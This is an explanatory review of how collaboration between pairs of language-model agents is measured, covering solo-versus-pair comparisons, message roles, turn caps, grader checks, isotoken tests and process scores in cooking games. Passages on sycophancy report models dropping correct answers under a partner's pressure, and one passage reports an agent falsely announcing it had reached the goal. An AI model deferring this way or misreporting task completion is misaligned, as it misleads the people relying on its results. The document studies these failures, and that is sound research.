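In both studies, after the solo agent answers, another prompt tells it to check its solution and revise it if necessary. Sun and colleagues argue that a pair goes over its answer several times in conversation, so the solo agent should have at least one chance to do the same. They measured the step's effect by comparing solo-full scores with and without it for three models.

| Model | Solo, with review | Solo, without review | Self-pair | Gap with review | Gap without review |
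|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.575 | 0.569 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.945 | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.076 | 0.030 |

The review step raises the solo score, so removing it shrinks the gap. The change is negligible for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gap falls by 60%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the review step doesn't create the gap, but they mistakenly add that removing it would, if anything, make the gap larger.

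All of Claude's improvement came on spatial tasks that require a path, and it averages about 0.13 per task over the 11 spatial tasks. In the transcripts, the model retraces its proposed route and removes invalid detours. Pairs could do this too, but nobody prompted them to. For this model, a large part of the measured gap therefore depends on a difference in instructions. A fairer comparison would ask both sides to check the final answer, or ask neither.

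### One move at a time

The maze study also gives the solo agent a chance to correct its route before grading, which the pair doesn't have. Davidson and colleagues ask the solo agent for a complete route as a list of coordinates, whereas each move the pair agrees on takes effect immediately.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes a fatal mistake on 5% of its moves. If it can't take moves back, it completes an eight-move route with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If it can review the whole route first and catch half of the mistakes, the probability rises to 0.975⁸, or about 82%. This gap arises even if the partners never misunderstand each other. The partner's approval offers some protection against mistakes, but the partner may be unable to see the cell the agent is moving to.

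The one-move rule can't explain the results outside the maze. Answering a question about a family tree or scheduling several events involves no moves, yet coordinating accounts for 86% of the loss on relational tasks and 80% on constraint tasks. Even for a spatial task, Sun and colleagues print a conversation in which one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro proposes an entire route and ends the game in the same message. The message limit also explains little of the loss. When Sun and colleagues discarded every run that reached it, the overall ratio gap fell only from 28.1% to 27.4%.

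In all of the tasks, the pair works over several messages while the solo agent gets everything at once. Working over several messages may lower performance even when there is no partner to understand. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested single models from 2025 and earlier under conditions that resemble the three used here. It compared how models performed when they received full instructions and when they received the same instructions in pieces. When all the pieces came in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their performance with the full instructions on average. When the pieces came one by one over a conversation, performance fell by 39%.

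These figures are similar to those for collaboration. On Sun and colleagues' tasks, an agent that received both views in one prompt kept between 93% and 97% of its solo-full score, and the large loss appeared only with conversation. The comparison is loose, since the models and tasks differ, and a model that receives its instructions gradually doesn't know at first what is missing. But it shows that a large drop can occur when only one model is working on the problem. Some of the loss that Sun and colleagues attribute to coordination may come from working through any long exchange.

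Separating collaboration from problem solving requires changing one thing at a time. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) does this to study when teams are worth using. It holds prompts, tools and computing budgets constant while varying the coordination structure and the model's capability. Split-information tasks need a similar comparison, with a single agent that has both views but must work step by step. In the maze, this agent would propose one move per message, receive a fixed reply confirming the move, and be unable to take anything back. Neither Davidson and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report such a run.

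The step-by-step agent's score could change how we interpret the 0.273 drop on spatial tasks that appears to come from coordinating. If it scored about 0.70, like the solo-distributed agent, the drop would come from having a partner and not from the format. If it scored about 0.43, like the pair, the same model would be doing just as badly without a partner who could misunderstand it.

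## Running the conversation and grading it

A pair's score also depends on how the experimenter connects the two models, when their conversation ends, and how a program extracts their answer. Errors in any of these steps can look like poor collaboration.

### Passing messages between two models

Developers build chat models to talk to one person. The model reads a list of messages, each with a role. System messages give standing instructions, user messages come from the person, and assistant messages are the model's own earlier replies. There is no role for a second agent, and providers' rules make it hard to improvise one. Some providers accept only one system message, and many reject two assistant messages in a row. Davidson and colleagues describe three methods for including a second agent that work with every provider.

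| Method | What the model receives | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Partner as user | The partner's messages, as if a person had written them | The model may agree too readily, as it tends to with users |
| Transcript | The whole conversation so far, written out as a script in one user message | The format is unfamiliar, because training prepares models to answer messages and not to add lines to a script |
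| Labelled prefixes | The partner's messages in the user role, each with a label naming the sender | The label may not fully remove the habit of deferring to users |

Davidson and colleagues use labelled prefixes to distinguish task instructions from the partner's messages. Their system message, which Sun and colleagues also use, explains that the user will relay messages to and from another agent without changing them. The label "user" then marks the instructions, and "other agent" marks the partner's messages. Each model sees its own messages in the assistant role and its partner's in the user role.

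There is some evidence that models defer to users. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models endorse a conflicting answer more often when it comes as a user's follow-up than when they see both answers side by side. This favours the transcript method, which puts both agents' statements in one message.

Moving the partner's words out of the user role can make a model more likely to abandon a correct answer. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 400 multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly, showing it arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. Llama gave up its correct answer on 76% of the questions when the arguments came in a user message, and on 98% when they appeared as its own earlier replies or as the output of a software tool. When the arguments were deliberately poor, the rate fell to 30%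 in the user role but stayed above 90% in the other two. Versions of the models without any chat training mostly switched at least as often, so a learned tendency to please users can't be the whole explanation.

The result comes from a small model that had to answer at once against three unanimous peers, which is very different from two agents discussing a maze. But it does show that the same text can have very different effects depending on its role, so comparing studies that pass messages differently is risky. Neither Davidson and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report running the same pairs under more than one method of passing messages, so nobody knows how much of the collaboration gap depends on the method.

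Labels on incoming messages also don't guarantee that an agent remembers which side it is on. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), customer agents dealing with seller agents began to talk like the seller in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of sale. The rate fell below 10% when agents had to state their own role alongside every message, although this test left out the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rates. Two agents in a maze have the same role, so they have less to confuse. Stating roles seems more useful for tasks with distinct roles, such as one agent describing an image and the other picking it out.

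### Ending the conversation

The maze instructions tell the agents to write "ACTI!" when they reach the goal. The conversation stops when either agent writes it or when they run out of turns. Both agents must approve every move, but not the decision to stop, so one agent's mistake can end the attempt early. Sun and colleagues print a rollout in which two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed to take one step to the right, and one of them then wrote "ACTI!". The attempt scored 0.083, the credit for one step out of twelve.

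Other tasks have the same problem. In the image-selection games of Eisenstein and colleagues, models often answered long before they had to, even after the researchers tuned the instructions to discourage it. Some models let the last turn pass without answering, which reminders on the final two turns fixed. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent a separate command for ending the conversation, which at least prevents an agent from ending it just by mentioning the closing phrase.

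A turn cap stops conversations that would otherwise go on indefinitely, but if it is too low, slow pairs would count as failures. In the two main studies, Davidson and colleagues allow 50 turns, while Sun and colleagues allow 50 exchanges, or up to 100 turns.

In Sun and colleagues' 17,600 self-pair rollouts, 4.02% of those that finished without a technical error reached the cap. The grader still read these transcripts and gave credit for any answer the agents had proposed.

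| Task family | Completed rollouts that reached the cap | Ratio gap, all rollouts | Ratio gap, without capped rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8.80% | 44.26% | 43.02% |
| Relational | 1.52% | 23.58% | 23.09% |
| Constraint satisfaction | 1.70% | 15.28% | 14.96% |
| All tasks | 4.02% | 28.06% | 27.37% |

Leaving out the capped rollouts doesn't tell us how they would have scored with more time, but assuming they would all have reached a perfect answer gives an upper limit on the cap's effect. Capped rollouts scored 0.242 on average, so under this assumption the average pair score would have risen by about 0.03, compared with an overall gap of about 0.22. On spatial tasks, the same assumption would remove 0.07 of a gap of 0.322, which is not negligible. However, capped spatial rollouts had earned only a fifth of the available credit after 100 messages, so few were probably close to succeeding.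 GPT-5 never reached the cap, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, reached it in 14% of rollouts. Sun and colleagues reasonably treat reaching the cap as a symptom of poor coordination.

### How many rollouts to run

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices a program makes when it generates a puzzle. Davidson and colleagues fix the seeds so that a model can't look better just because it was given easier mazes. Sun and colleagues use consecutive seeds, which also determine how each puzzle is split between the agents.

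A seed doesn't fix the conversation, though, and differences between one run and the next multiply when two models reply to each other. Davidson and colleagues therefore ran at least 100 rollouts for each self-pair and at least 50 for each mixed pair, and report 95% confidence intervals. For a success rate p over n rollouts, the interval is roughly

```
p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)
```

If a pair succeeds half the time, the formula gives ±0.14 with 50 rollouts and ±0.10 with 100. Halving the interval takes four times as many rollouts. The formula is misleading when all of a pair's rollouts fail or all succeed. When GPT-4.1-mini opened the conversation with Grok-3, no rollout reached the goal, and the published interval is 0.00 ± 0.00, even though a pair with a true success rate of 7% could plausibly fail 50 times in a row.

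Long conversations make extra rollouts expensive because a model has to read the whole conversation again before each message. If messages average K tokens, the agent writing message number t reads t − 1 earlier ones. Over T turns, the average amount of conversation read per message is

```
K × (0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)) / T = K × (T − 1) / 2
```

With 100-token messages and 50 turns, an agent reads an average of 2,450 tokens of earlier messages per turn. The agents write 5,000 tokens in total but read 122,500. With 100 turns they would read 495,000, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the reading. The task instructions add a fixed amount to each turn. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that many laboratories probably couldn't afford to repeat their study.

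### From conversation to route

The agents may write in any format, so no simple program can find their route in the transcript. Davidson and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as a grader to extract it. The grader goes through the conversation turn by turn, separates moves that both agents agreed on from moves they only considered, and records how the agents named the cells.

An ordinary program then checks the route against the full maze. Because the grader may have misjudged the naming scheme, the program tries all sixteen. In the four-by-four maze shown earlier, the route goes right, right, down, right, down, down. Agents who put the column first would call the second cell (2,1). If the program reads the row first, the route fails immediately because (2,1) is a wall, but the whole route is valid with the column first, so the program uses that reading.

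Giving full marks to any route that is valid under a single convention is fair to agents who share an unusual one, but it can also hide a misunderstanding. One agent may propose every move of a valid route while the other agrees but pictures different cells, and the pair still gets full marks. The score shows that the agents agreed on the words of a correct route, which is slightly less than showing that they understood each other.

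Sun and colleagues divide the work the same way and use GPT-4o-mini as the grader for every model and task. The program that assigns the score is deterministic, as their design rules require, but its input comes from the grader, which has a random element.

### Partial credit and full success

Full success means that the agents reached the goal by a valid route. Davidson and colleagues also give partial credit:

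```
score = (a − b) / a
```

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance to the goal from the agents' last valid position. With a shortest route of 8 steps, the scores are:

| Where the agents end up | b | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 0 | 1 |
| 3 steps short of it | 3 | 0.625 |
| Back at the start | 8 | 0 |
| 10 steps away | 10 | −0.25 |

The formula does not penalize detours. In one rollout, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 visited almost every open cell and used all 50 turns to reach the goal, which still counts as a perfect result.

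Sun and colleagues score the maze differently, dividing the number of valid steps by the length of the shortest route. Suppose the shortest route is eight steps, and the agents walk three steps into a dead end and stop, 11 steps from the goal. Davidson and colleagues' formula gives −0.375, while Sun and colleagues' gives +0.375 because all three steps were valid. Partial scores from the two studies therefore aren't interchangeable.

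Partial credit can be a poor guide to how often a pair fully succeeds. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini average 0.39 on partial credit but solve the maze in only 1% of rollouts. Two copies of Grok-3 average almost the same partial credit, 0.41, but succeed in 13%.

A rough calculation shows that the first result is unusual. If agents had the same chance of getting each step of an eight-step route right, an average of 0.39 would imply a chance of about 78.5% per step, and they would complete the route about 14% of the time (0.785⁸). Grok-3 comes close to this rate, but GPT-4.1-mini falls far below it. GPT-4.1-mini's errors must be unevenly spread, with pairs typically getting some way along the route and then failing, though the scores don't show why.

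Reporting only full success would also hide differences. Two copies of Command-R, a model from Cohere, never reached the goal and averaged 0.20 on partial credit, about half of GPT-4.1-mini's score, even though the two models have nearly identical success rates. Full success usually matters more to someone deciding whether to deploy a pair, since a route that stops three steps short is of little use. Partial credit is more informative for comparing weak models or detecting small improvements.

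### Checking the grader

Davidson and colleagues tested their grader on transcripts from 15 models. GPT-4.1 graded each transcript three times, and in a separate check o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same transcripts. The table shows how well the verdicts on full success agreed, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Graders | Solo answers | Self-pair conversations |
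|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, three times | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Agreement is good throughout but lower for conversations. A solo agent gives its route as one list, whereas the grader of a conversation has to decide which proposals the partners accepted. Most disputes concern successes. At least one of the three graders disagreed in 29% of the conversations that GPT-4.1 had originally recorded as successes and 5% of those it had recorded as failures.

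When Davidson and colleagues checked the grading with different graders, the majority verdict on self-pairs differed significantly from the original one, so it is a little too strong for them to report finding no statistically significant noise from grading. The practical effect was small, since using the majority verdict changed average partial credit by about 0.01, far less than the gaps they report. They also found no sign that an OpenAI grader favoured OpenAI models.

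Sun and colleagues validated the judge that labels the agents' behaviour, but they report no such check of the grader that extracts answers. The check matters because the grader, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model and conversations are harder to grade than solo answers. If it misses correct answers more often in conversations, the gap will look larger than it is. A stronger model could grade a sample of the same transcripts to measure this error.

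### Measurement errors that look like model failures

Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong, because the same program processes all their output. Davidson and colleagues found several such errors by reading transcripts. Two copies of GPT-5 reached the goal in 97% of rollouts, and the remaining failures occurred because the program didn't recognise cells written as "r1c2" (row 1, column 2). GPT-5 may therefore have no collaboration gap on this maze.

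The program also recorded a failure when the copies of Claude Sonnet 4 set off in different directions, because it was designed to track one shared position. Their success rate of 23% is probably too low as a result. But some pairs also showed a real weakness, repeatedly asking each other to confirm the last move instead of proposing the next one. Davidson and colleagues consider parsing problems too rare to explain the overall gap, which seems right because they found few in a large number of manual checks.

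Command-A, another Cohere model, tended to wrongly conclude that it had reached the goal and write the closing phrase too early. Davidson and colleagues noticed this too late in the experiment to change the instructions, and they treat its scores as a lower bound. The error is only partly an artefact of the experiment, because an agent that wrongly announces success would also be a poor partner in real work, though its partner there might have a chance to object.

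Differences in the instructions can also affect the gap. Both sets of instructions urged agents to hurry, but only the solo agent was told that it had one attempt and should plan its moves carefully. This advice and the extra chance to review its route gave the solo agent more encouragement to be careful. Rerunning a few models with matching instructions would show how much difference the instructions make.

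Some rollouts fail for reasons unrelated to either agent. In Sun and colleagues' study, technical errors ended 1.95% of self-pair rollouts. Some maze transcripts triggered a provider's content filter, apparently because of the rows of symbols for hidden cells. The published spatial score for pairs, 0.426, is about 0.013 lower than the score from completed rollouts alone, so the failed calls may have counted as zeros. That would explain only a small part of the spatial gap, but rerunning or excluding those puzzles would easily avoid it.

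## Testing whether models make use of extra turns

A higher turn cap gives a slow pair time to finish, but it also lets both agents say more. A better score with more turns therefore doesn't show that they made good use of the conversation. Eisenstein and colleagues address this with a test they call isotoken evaluation, in which the total number of tokens each player may write stays the same and only the number of turns changes. With the usual 128 tokens per player, the limits are:

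| Turns | Messages per player | Token limit per message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 128 |
| 4 | 2 | 64 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 |

In the two-turn game, one player sums up what it knows in a single message and the other uses the last turn to answer, so there is no back-and-forth. A model that gains from conversation should beat this baseline when it has enough turns to ask questions and react to the replies.

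### Why extra turns should never hurt

A pair with more turns can always fall back on the baseline. In the 16-turn game, the first player can cut its 128-token summary into eight pieces, and the second can send filler until it has all of them and then answer. If V(t) is the best average score that any two players could achieve with t turns, then

```
V(t) ≥ V(2)   for t = 4, 8 and 16
```

Eisenstein and colleagues' broader claim that players can spread any dialogue over more turns isn't quite true when each turn gets an equal share of the tokens. Suppose A and B fill a four-turn game by alternating 64-token messages, starting with A. With eight turns of 32 tokens, A's first message takes turns 1 and 3, and B's reply takes turns 4 and 6. That leaves A only turn 7 for its second message, which is half the space it needs. A small drop between four and eight turns could therefore come from the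 rules, but ideal players would never fall below the two-turn baseline.

Real players also have overhead. If every message opens with four tokens of greeting, a player loses 3% of its budget in the two-turn game and 25% in the 16-turn game. *PACE* (2026), a study of how coordination and computing budgets affect multi-agent systems, gives a formula for a stricter budget that also covers instructions and repeated history:

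```
B_eff = max(0, (B − ΣC_k) / (K × T))
```

Here B is the total budget, C_k is the amount agent k uses for instructions and copied history, K is the number of agents, and T is the number of rounds. B_eff is what remains for each message, and it shrinks quickly as rounds are added. Isotoken evaluation largely avoids this problem because it counts only the text the players send each other.

It also leaves out the models' thinking tokens. Each player can think eight times in the 16-turn game but once in the two-turn game. This favours the longer game, so it could explain a score that rises with more turns, but not one that falls. The advantage may be smaller than the number of turns suggests. In the 720 negotiation games of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents thought less per round as the games went on.

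### Results game by game

Eisenstein and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of each game with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two small open models, Qwen-VL8B and Gemma3-12B. They tested the Gemini models with and without thinking. In most cases, extra turns did not improve results.

The clearest decline came in image selection, where every model did worse as the turns increased, with both photographs and geometric shapes.

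Scores changed little on the questions about a pair of images, but Gemini 2.5 Pro moved in opposite directions with and without thinking:

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 turns | 16 turns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 61.5% | 58.8% | −2.7 points |
| Without thinking | 53.2% | 59.3% | +6.1 points |

If we treat the runs as independent samples, each change has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so the fall could be due to chance, but the rise probably isn't. With 16 turns, the version without thinking does about as well as the one with it, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that conversation and thinking may play similar roles. If so, the extra turns may have helped more by giving the model room to work through the question than by letting it learn from its partner.

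In chess, the thinking models did far better than the rest, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 91.4% and Flash 83.4% over eight turns. Without thinking, both improved somewhat as the turns increased, while the other three models stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. Comparing piece counts takes only a few words, but Pro was the only model to do it, and it sometimes miscounted. The others tended to list an arbitrary selection of pieces and then guess. Chess was also the only game in which models regularly exceeded the length limit, and the program cut off the excess. The instructions give the limit in words, but a square's name, such as "A8", probably uses more tokens than an ordinary word.

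Scores in the record-matching game rose substantially with more turns, but mainly because the models did so badly with few. They usually proposed one person per message, even when they had room for several, so their success depended on how many guesses they got. For example, a player who names a different one of nine people at random in each message will have named the shared one with probability 1/9 after one message and 8/9 after eight. With 16 turns, the program that proposes random records beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking. In one successful dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Flash happened to mention the right Isabella in its last message, and its partner selected her without checking her allergy. A rising score in this game is weak evidence of better conversation unless the model also outscores the random program.

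### Stopping too soon

Image selection declines because the guesser answers too early. With 16 turns available in the photograph game, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average. At 16 tokens per message, the two players together used less than 64 tokens, under a quarter of what was available. In one failed game with shapes, the describer mentioned a black and white pattern with diagonal stripes, and the guesser immediately picked the wrong image, even though it had been instructed that asking for clarification was better than guessing wrongly.

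In the two-turn game, the describer can give many details before the guesser can answer. In the 16-turn game, the guesser can answer after 16 tokens, and often does so after only one or two more messages. Judging when one knows enough is part of collaborating, so the test is fair to penalise answering too early. But we can't tell from the decline how well the models would use a long conversation if they stayed in it. Making the guesser wait until the final turn to answer would separate this skill from judging when to answer.

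Very short messages may also hurt performance by themselves. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of GPT-5.5 agents legal problems in which each agent held part of the source documents. Raising the limit on each message from 32 tokens, as in the eight-turn games above, to 128, as in the two-turn games, increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 brought no further gain. However, longer messages also let the team say more in total, which may explain some of the improvement.

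Short messages can't be the whole explanation, though. Eisenstein and colleagues also added turns while keeping the limit per message fixed, which gave the players more tokens overall. Neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash improved consistently in image selection or the paired-image questions. In chess, Gemini 3.5 Flash did improve with more turns, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off improved only when the two players had at least 1,024 tokens between them, four times the main budget. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the chess gains to the extra tokens, which let players describe their boards more fully.

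### Does the way models talk explain it?

Sycophancy, or agreeing with a partner too readily, was one possible cause of lower scores. In the eight-turn chess games, a player proposed an answer before the final turn in 42.9% of dialogues for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking and 21.4% for Pro. The proposals that partners accepted were right 90.0% of the time for Flash and 95.0% for Pro, above the models' overall accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that this kind of agreement doesn't significantly lower the score. However, Pro accepted wrong proposals at about the rate expected by chance, and Flash accepted them more often, so partners were poor at catching mistakes.

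Much of the sycophancy was stylistic. Gemini 2.5 Pro apologised in 19.6% of its eight-turn chess dialogues. In one game, a Flash player apologised for misplacing a bishop, then put it on the same square again. A model acting as judge found sycophancy in 16% to 20% of chess dialogues, with no clear link to success.

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how much new content the dialogues carried, using a lexical density score. The score is 100 times the share of content words times a novelty measure, which is higher when messages use different words from one another. It stayed fairly constant as the number of turns increased and did not correlate with success. In chess, for example, Gemma3-12B had the highest density but scored no better than chance.

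A third measure looks at coherence, meaning how smoothly each message follows from the one before:

```
coherence = 3C + 2R + S
```

C is the share of messages that keep the same topic in focus, R the share that keep it but make something else more prominent, and S the share that move smoothly to a new topic. Abrupt changes add nothing, so the score runs from 0 to 3. Most dialogues scored between 1 and 2, and coherence was flat or rose with more turns. A conversation can be coherent without making progress. The record-matching dialogues reached almost 2.20 because in each message a player answered the last question and asked another, even while mostly guessing.

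### People playing the same game

For the photograph game, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the models with recordings of people. The human pairs used about 60 words per dialogue, or about 78 tokens at the paper's rate of 1.3 tokens per word. The models used fewer than 50 tokens per player, and so fewer than 100 per pair, in every setting except GPT-4o's two-turn games. Eisenstein and colleagues describe people's accuracy as comparable to the models' in their summary but as higher in their conclusion, where they also say that people used far fewer tokens. The totals are too close to support "far fewer". Still, people did at least as well with a short conversation, while the models left more than half of their allowance unused.

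People's dialogues were also less lexically dense, with an average density of 24.95 compared with 40 to 70 for the models, and 89% of the human dialogues contained an "okay", an "um" or something similar. Some of this comes from speaking instead of typing, but acknowledgements are also part of grounding. The human dialogues had a coherence score of 0.86, higher than that of every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro without thinking.

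The difference in length is much clearer in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), which also compares people and models identifying things from descriptions. In successful rounds, the models averaged about 59 tokens per turn and people 7. Failed rounds tended to be much longer than successful ones.

### Do newer models gain from longer conversations?

Newer Gemini models show similar trends in the isotoken test. Evidence on other recent models comes from experiments that don't fix the number of tokens. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model trade resources and varied the message limit from 2 to 12. When each GPT-5.1 agent knew only how much it valued the resources itself, raising the limit from 2 to 12 increased the pair's total gains by 30.6 percentage points of the possible maximum. When the agents also knew each other's values,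 the increase was only 2.8 points. Eight of the ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, benefited more from the extra messages when they knew less about their partner. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 were the exceptions.

This suggests that conversation can make up for missing information, which we would not expect from the isotoken results. But the two-message game is a much weaker baseline here. The first agent must make an offer before hearing from its partner, who can only accept or reject it. With 12 messages, each agent can make up to five offers. Each agent was also negotiating for the best deal for itself, and the comparison used only six markets. The result is good evidence that recent models gain from negotiating, but it doesn't show that negotiating would beat a single good summary with the same number of tokens.

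Other studies find that agents make most of their progress in the early turns. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a test of how agents share and protect information, conversations lasted 18 rounds and averaged about 33 messages. Useful exchange levelled off by round 4, and most agents that still lacked a piece of information by then never obtained it. Chu and colleagues also report that most gains come early in their reasoning and scheduling tasks, where agents mainly need to exchange missing clues or rule out meeting times. Stopping at that point is sensible if agents have already shared everything relevant, but the SOTOPIA-TOM agents kept talking without asking for the information they still lacked.

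Models sometimes succeed late in a conversation. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents up to 30 turns on four kinds of puzzle. Of the conversations still running at turn 12, 37% eventually succeeded, compared with 19% of those still running at turn 20. All the conversations that finished within six turns succeeded, but this doesn't show that short conversations are better, because only success could end one before the limit. The success rate may fall partly because the conversations that run longer involve harder puzzles, though Hernandez and Wilson also found agents repeating strategies that had already failed.

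More talk does not necessarily help either. Shi and colleagues let agents write unrestricted messages about a split maze, and success stayed close to zero in every round, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the full mazes alone. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a test that takes place in a game world, the model that sent the most messages came third of four. What the agents ask for can matter a great deal. *Consilience* (2026) adds a controller that decides which evidence to request, which agent should provide it and when to stop. The strongest controller reached an average accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.26 when the agents spoke in a fixed order.

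## Scoring how the work was done in longer tasks

Most of the scores so far have been outcome measures, which grade only the final result, such as the route, the answer or the chosen image. A process measure scores how the agents worked together to reach that result. The two scores are more likely to differ in tasks that take dozens of actions, because there is more work to divide and more time for something to go wrong.

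A team can finish a task despite poor cooperation if one agent is able to do most of the work. *Who Is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) paired trained agents with people and with models of people in the game Overcooked, and measured how much each player's actions relied on the other's. It described the game in STRIPS, a planning notation that lists what must be true before an action and what the action makes true. If one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the second action depends on the first. Earlier work had called these agents cooperative because they earned high rewards, but the paper found little dependence between the partners' actions.

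That isn't always a fault, because in an open kitchen, two cooks who each make their own soup may finish sooner than two who keep passing things to each other. The measure is most useful for checking whether success in a task reflects cooperation at all.

Agents can also cooperate well and still fail the task. One wrong delivery can waste a pair's long run of well-coordinated work, and that pair and one that never got started both count as failures in a success rate. Partial credit measures how far the agents got, but not whether they asked each other for the right things or who did the work.

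### Asking for help and answering

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind *The Collaboration Tax*) rebuilds the cooking game so that neither agent can finish alone. Alice has the ingredients, the dishes, a chopping board and a blender. Bob has a pot, an oven and the place to deliver finished food. They share only a counter, and only one of them knows the recipe. For baked pumpkin soup, Alice cuts a pumpkin and passes Bob the slices and then a dish. Bob bakes the slices, cooks them in the pot, fills the dish and delivers it.

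The agents can talk freely, but one that wants its partner to act must also write the action in a fixed form, such as a request to pick up an apple from the dispenser. A program can then compare requests and actions with correct sequences that the researchers wrote out by hand for each of 30 recipes. Where a recipe allows several orders, the program uses the one that fits best. The basic measure is the trajectory efficiency score (TES), calculated for one agent at a time:

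```
TES = (1 + β²) × D / (m + β² × n)
```

Here m is the number of actions in the correct sequence, n is the number the agent took, and D is how many steps of the sequence it completed in order, starting from the first. The constant β, set to 0.95, controls how much wasted actions affect the score.

In the paper's example, an agent should pick up tofu, put it on the chopping board, cut it, pick up the pieces and place them on the counter. The agent gets the first three steps right, then picks up an egg and places it on the counter instead. A common text-matching score gives 0.8 because four of the five actions appear in the correct sequence, but TES gives 0.6 because the tofu never reached the counter.

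Progress completeness is the average TES of the two agents when the rollout ends. The other two measures use the change in TES. Initiating capability is the share of required collaborations in which an agent's request would raise its partner's TES. Responding capability is the share in which the partner's actions in response actually raise it. Suppose Alice has cut the tofu, which puts her TES at 0.74. If Bob asks her to pick up the pieces, his request counts as correct because doing so would raise her TES to 0.88. A request for an egg would count as wrong because fulfilling it would lower her TES to 0.66.

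By the same arithmetic, progress completeness can score an unfinished job higher than a finished one. An agent that does four of the five steps and stops scores 0.88, while one that does all five but wastes two actions scores 0.84. Progress completeness should therefore be reported with a success rate.

The published paper reports 2025 results for 13 models, none of which is close to the current best. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that the models understood the goal well but were weak at starting collaboration and at adapting as the task went on. Another version of the paper, with fewer models, gives scores for six levels of difficulty. The levels differ mainly in how many actions one agent must perform for the other, from two at level 1 to at least 17 at level 6. Each level has five recipes, each run ten times, so every success rate comes from about 50 rollouts.

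| Level | GPT-4o, success | GPT-4o, progress completeness | DeepSeek-V3, success | DeepSeek-V3, progress completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 85.9 | 88% | 77.7 |
| 2 | 86% | 85.0 | 76% | 71.9 |
| 3 | 68% | 76.6 | 56% | 66.6 |
| 4 | 34% | 44.4 | 22% | 50.0 |
| 5 | 2% | 29.1 | 4% | 30.4 |
| 6 | 4% | 22.5 | 6% | 33.4 |

At level 4, GPT-4o finished more often but DeepSeek-V3 had the higher progress completeness, so the choice of measure decides which model looks better.

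Longer recipes offer more chances to fail, but this explains only part of the decline. If GPT-4o had got each collaborative action right about 97% of the time, as it did at level 1, it would have completed about 59% of recipes with 17 such actions, but it completed 4%. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also found that agents performed steps late in a recipe worse than identical steps near the start. Five pairs of people did well at every level, even with only ten seconds to think and talk at each step.

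Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding than at initiating, which a success rate would not have revealed. The researchers then looked at how two Qwen models distributed their attention over the prompt. The models attended more to the recipe in failed requests and more to the rules for collaborating in successful ones. Shifting attention towards the successful pattern improved performance on the failed cases by 35% to 64% and had little effect on the others.

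These measures suit tasks with a fixed procedure, especially when a developer wants to know whether asking or answering is the problem. Their accuracy depends on the list of correct sequences. Sun, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could list every good sequence in a more complex environment, and a sensible one missing from the list would look like a mistake. The initiating score also cannot credit anticipation, because if Alice brings a dish before Bob asks for it, there is no request to score.

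### When either cook could manage alone

*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses the same kitchen but lets both agents reach every station. Both know the recipe, and they can't send requests. Almost every rollout succeeds in this setup, so the study counts how many dishes the agents deliver in 50 steps. This is still an outcome measure, but it can distinguish between pairs that all succeed.

*Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 extension of Collab-Overcooked, keeps the conversation and adds kitchens in which either agent could finish alone but cooperating can save effort. The study checks the record of each rollout for signs of wasted effort: redundant actions, requests that the partner fulfilled late or never, and moves that the checking program had to correct. Across three families of models, teams with high success rates often had many of these problems. Their efficiency also depended strongly on which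 model played which role. Prompts that encouraged agents to reason about what their partner knew improved some of the measures but didn't reliably solve the problems.

Counts like these are most useful when success rates are near 100%, but they need interpreting. An unfulfilled request is a failure to cooperate only if the request made sense. If Bob asks for a second pumpkin by mistake, Alice is right to ignore him. An agent could also get a perfect record by never asking for anything.

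### Tracing which actions contributed

Checking actions against a list of correct sequences becomes impractical when many agents can reach a goal in many ways. *AgentWorld* instead works backwards from the result. It has 100 human-written tasks set in an online role-playing game, plus 100 model-generated variants. Each task involves 3 to 20 agents with different skills and equipment, and 45 of the original 100 involve only three. Each agent takes one action per round, and sending a chat message counts as that action. The abstract mentions more than 50 rounds, but the limits range from 25 to 55 and average 38.

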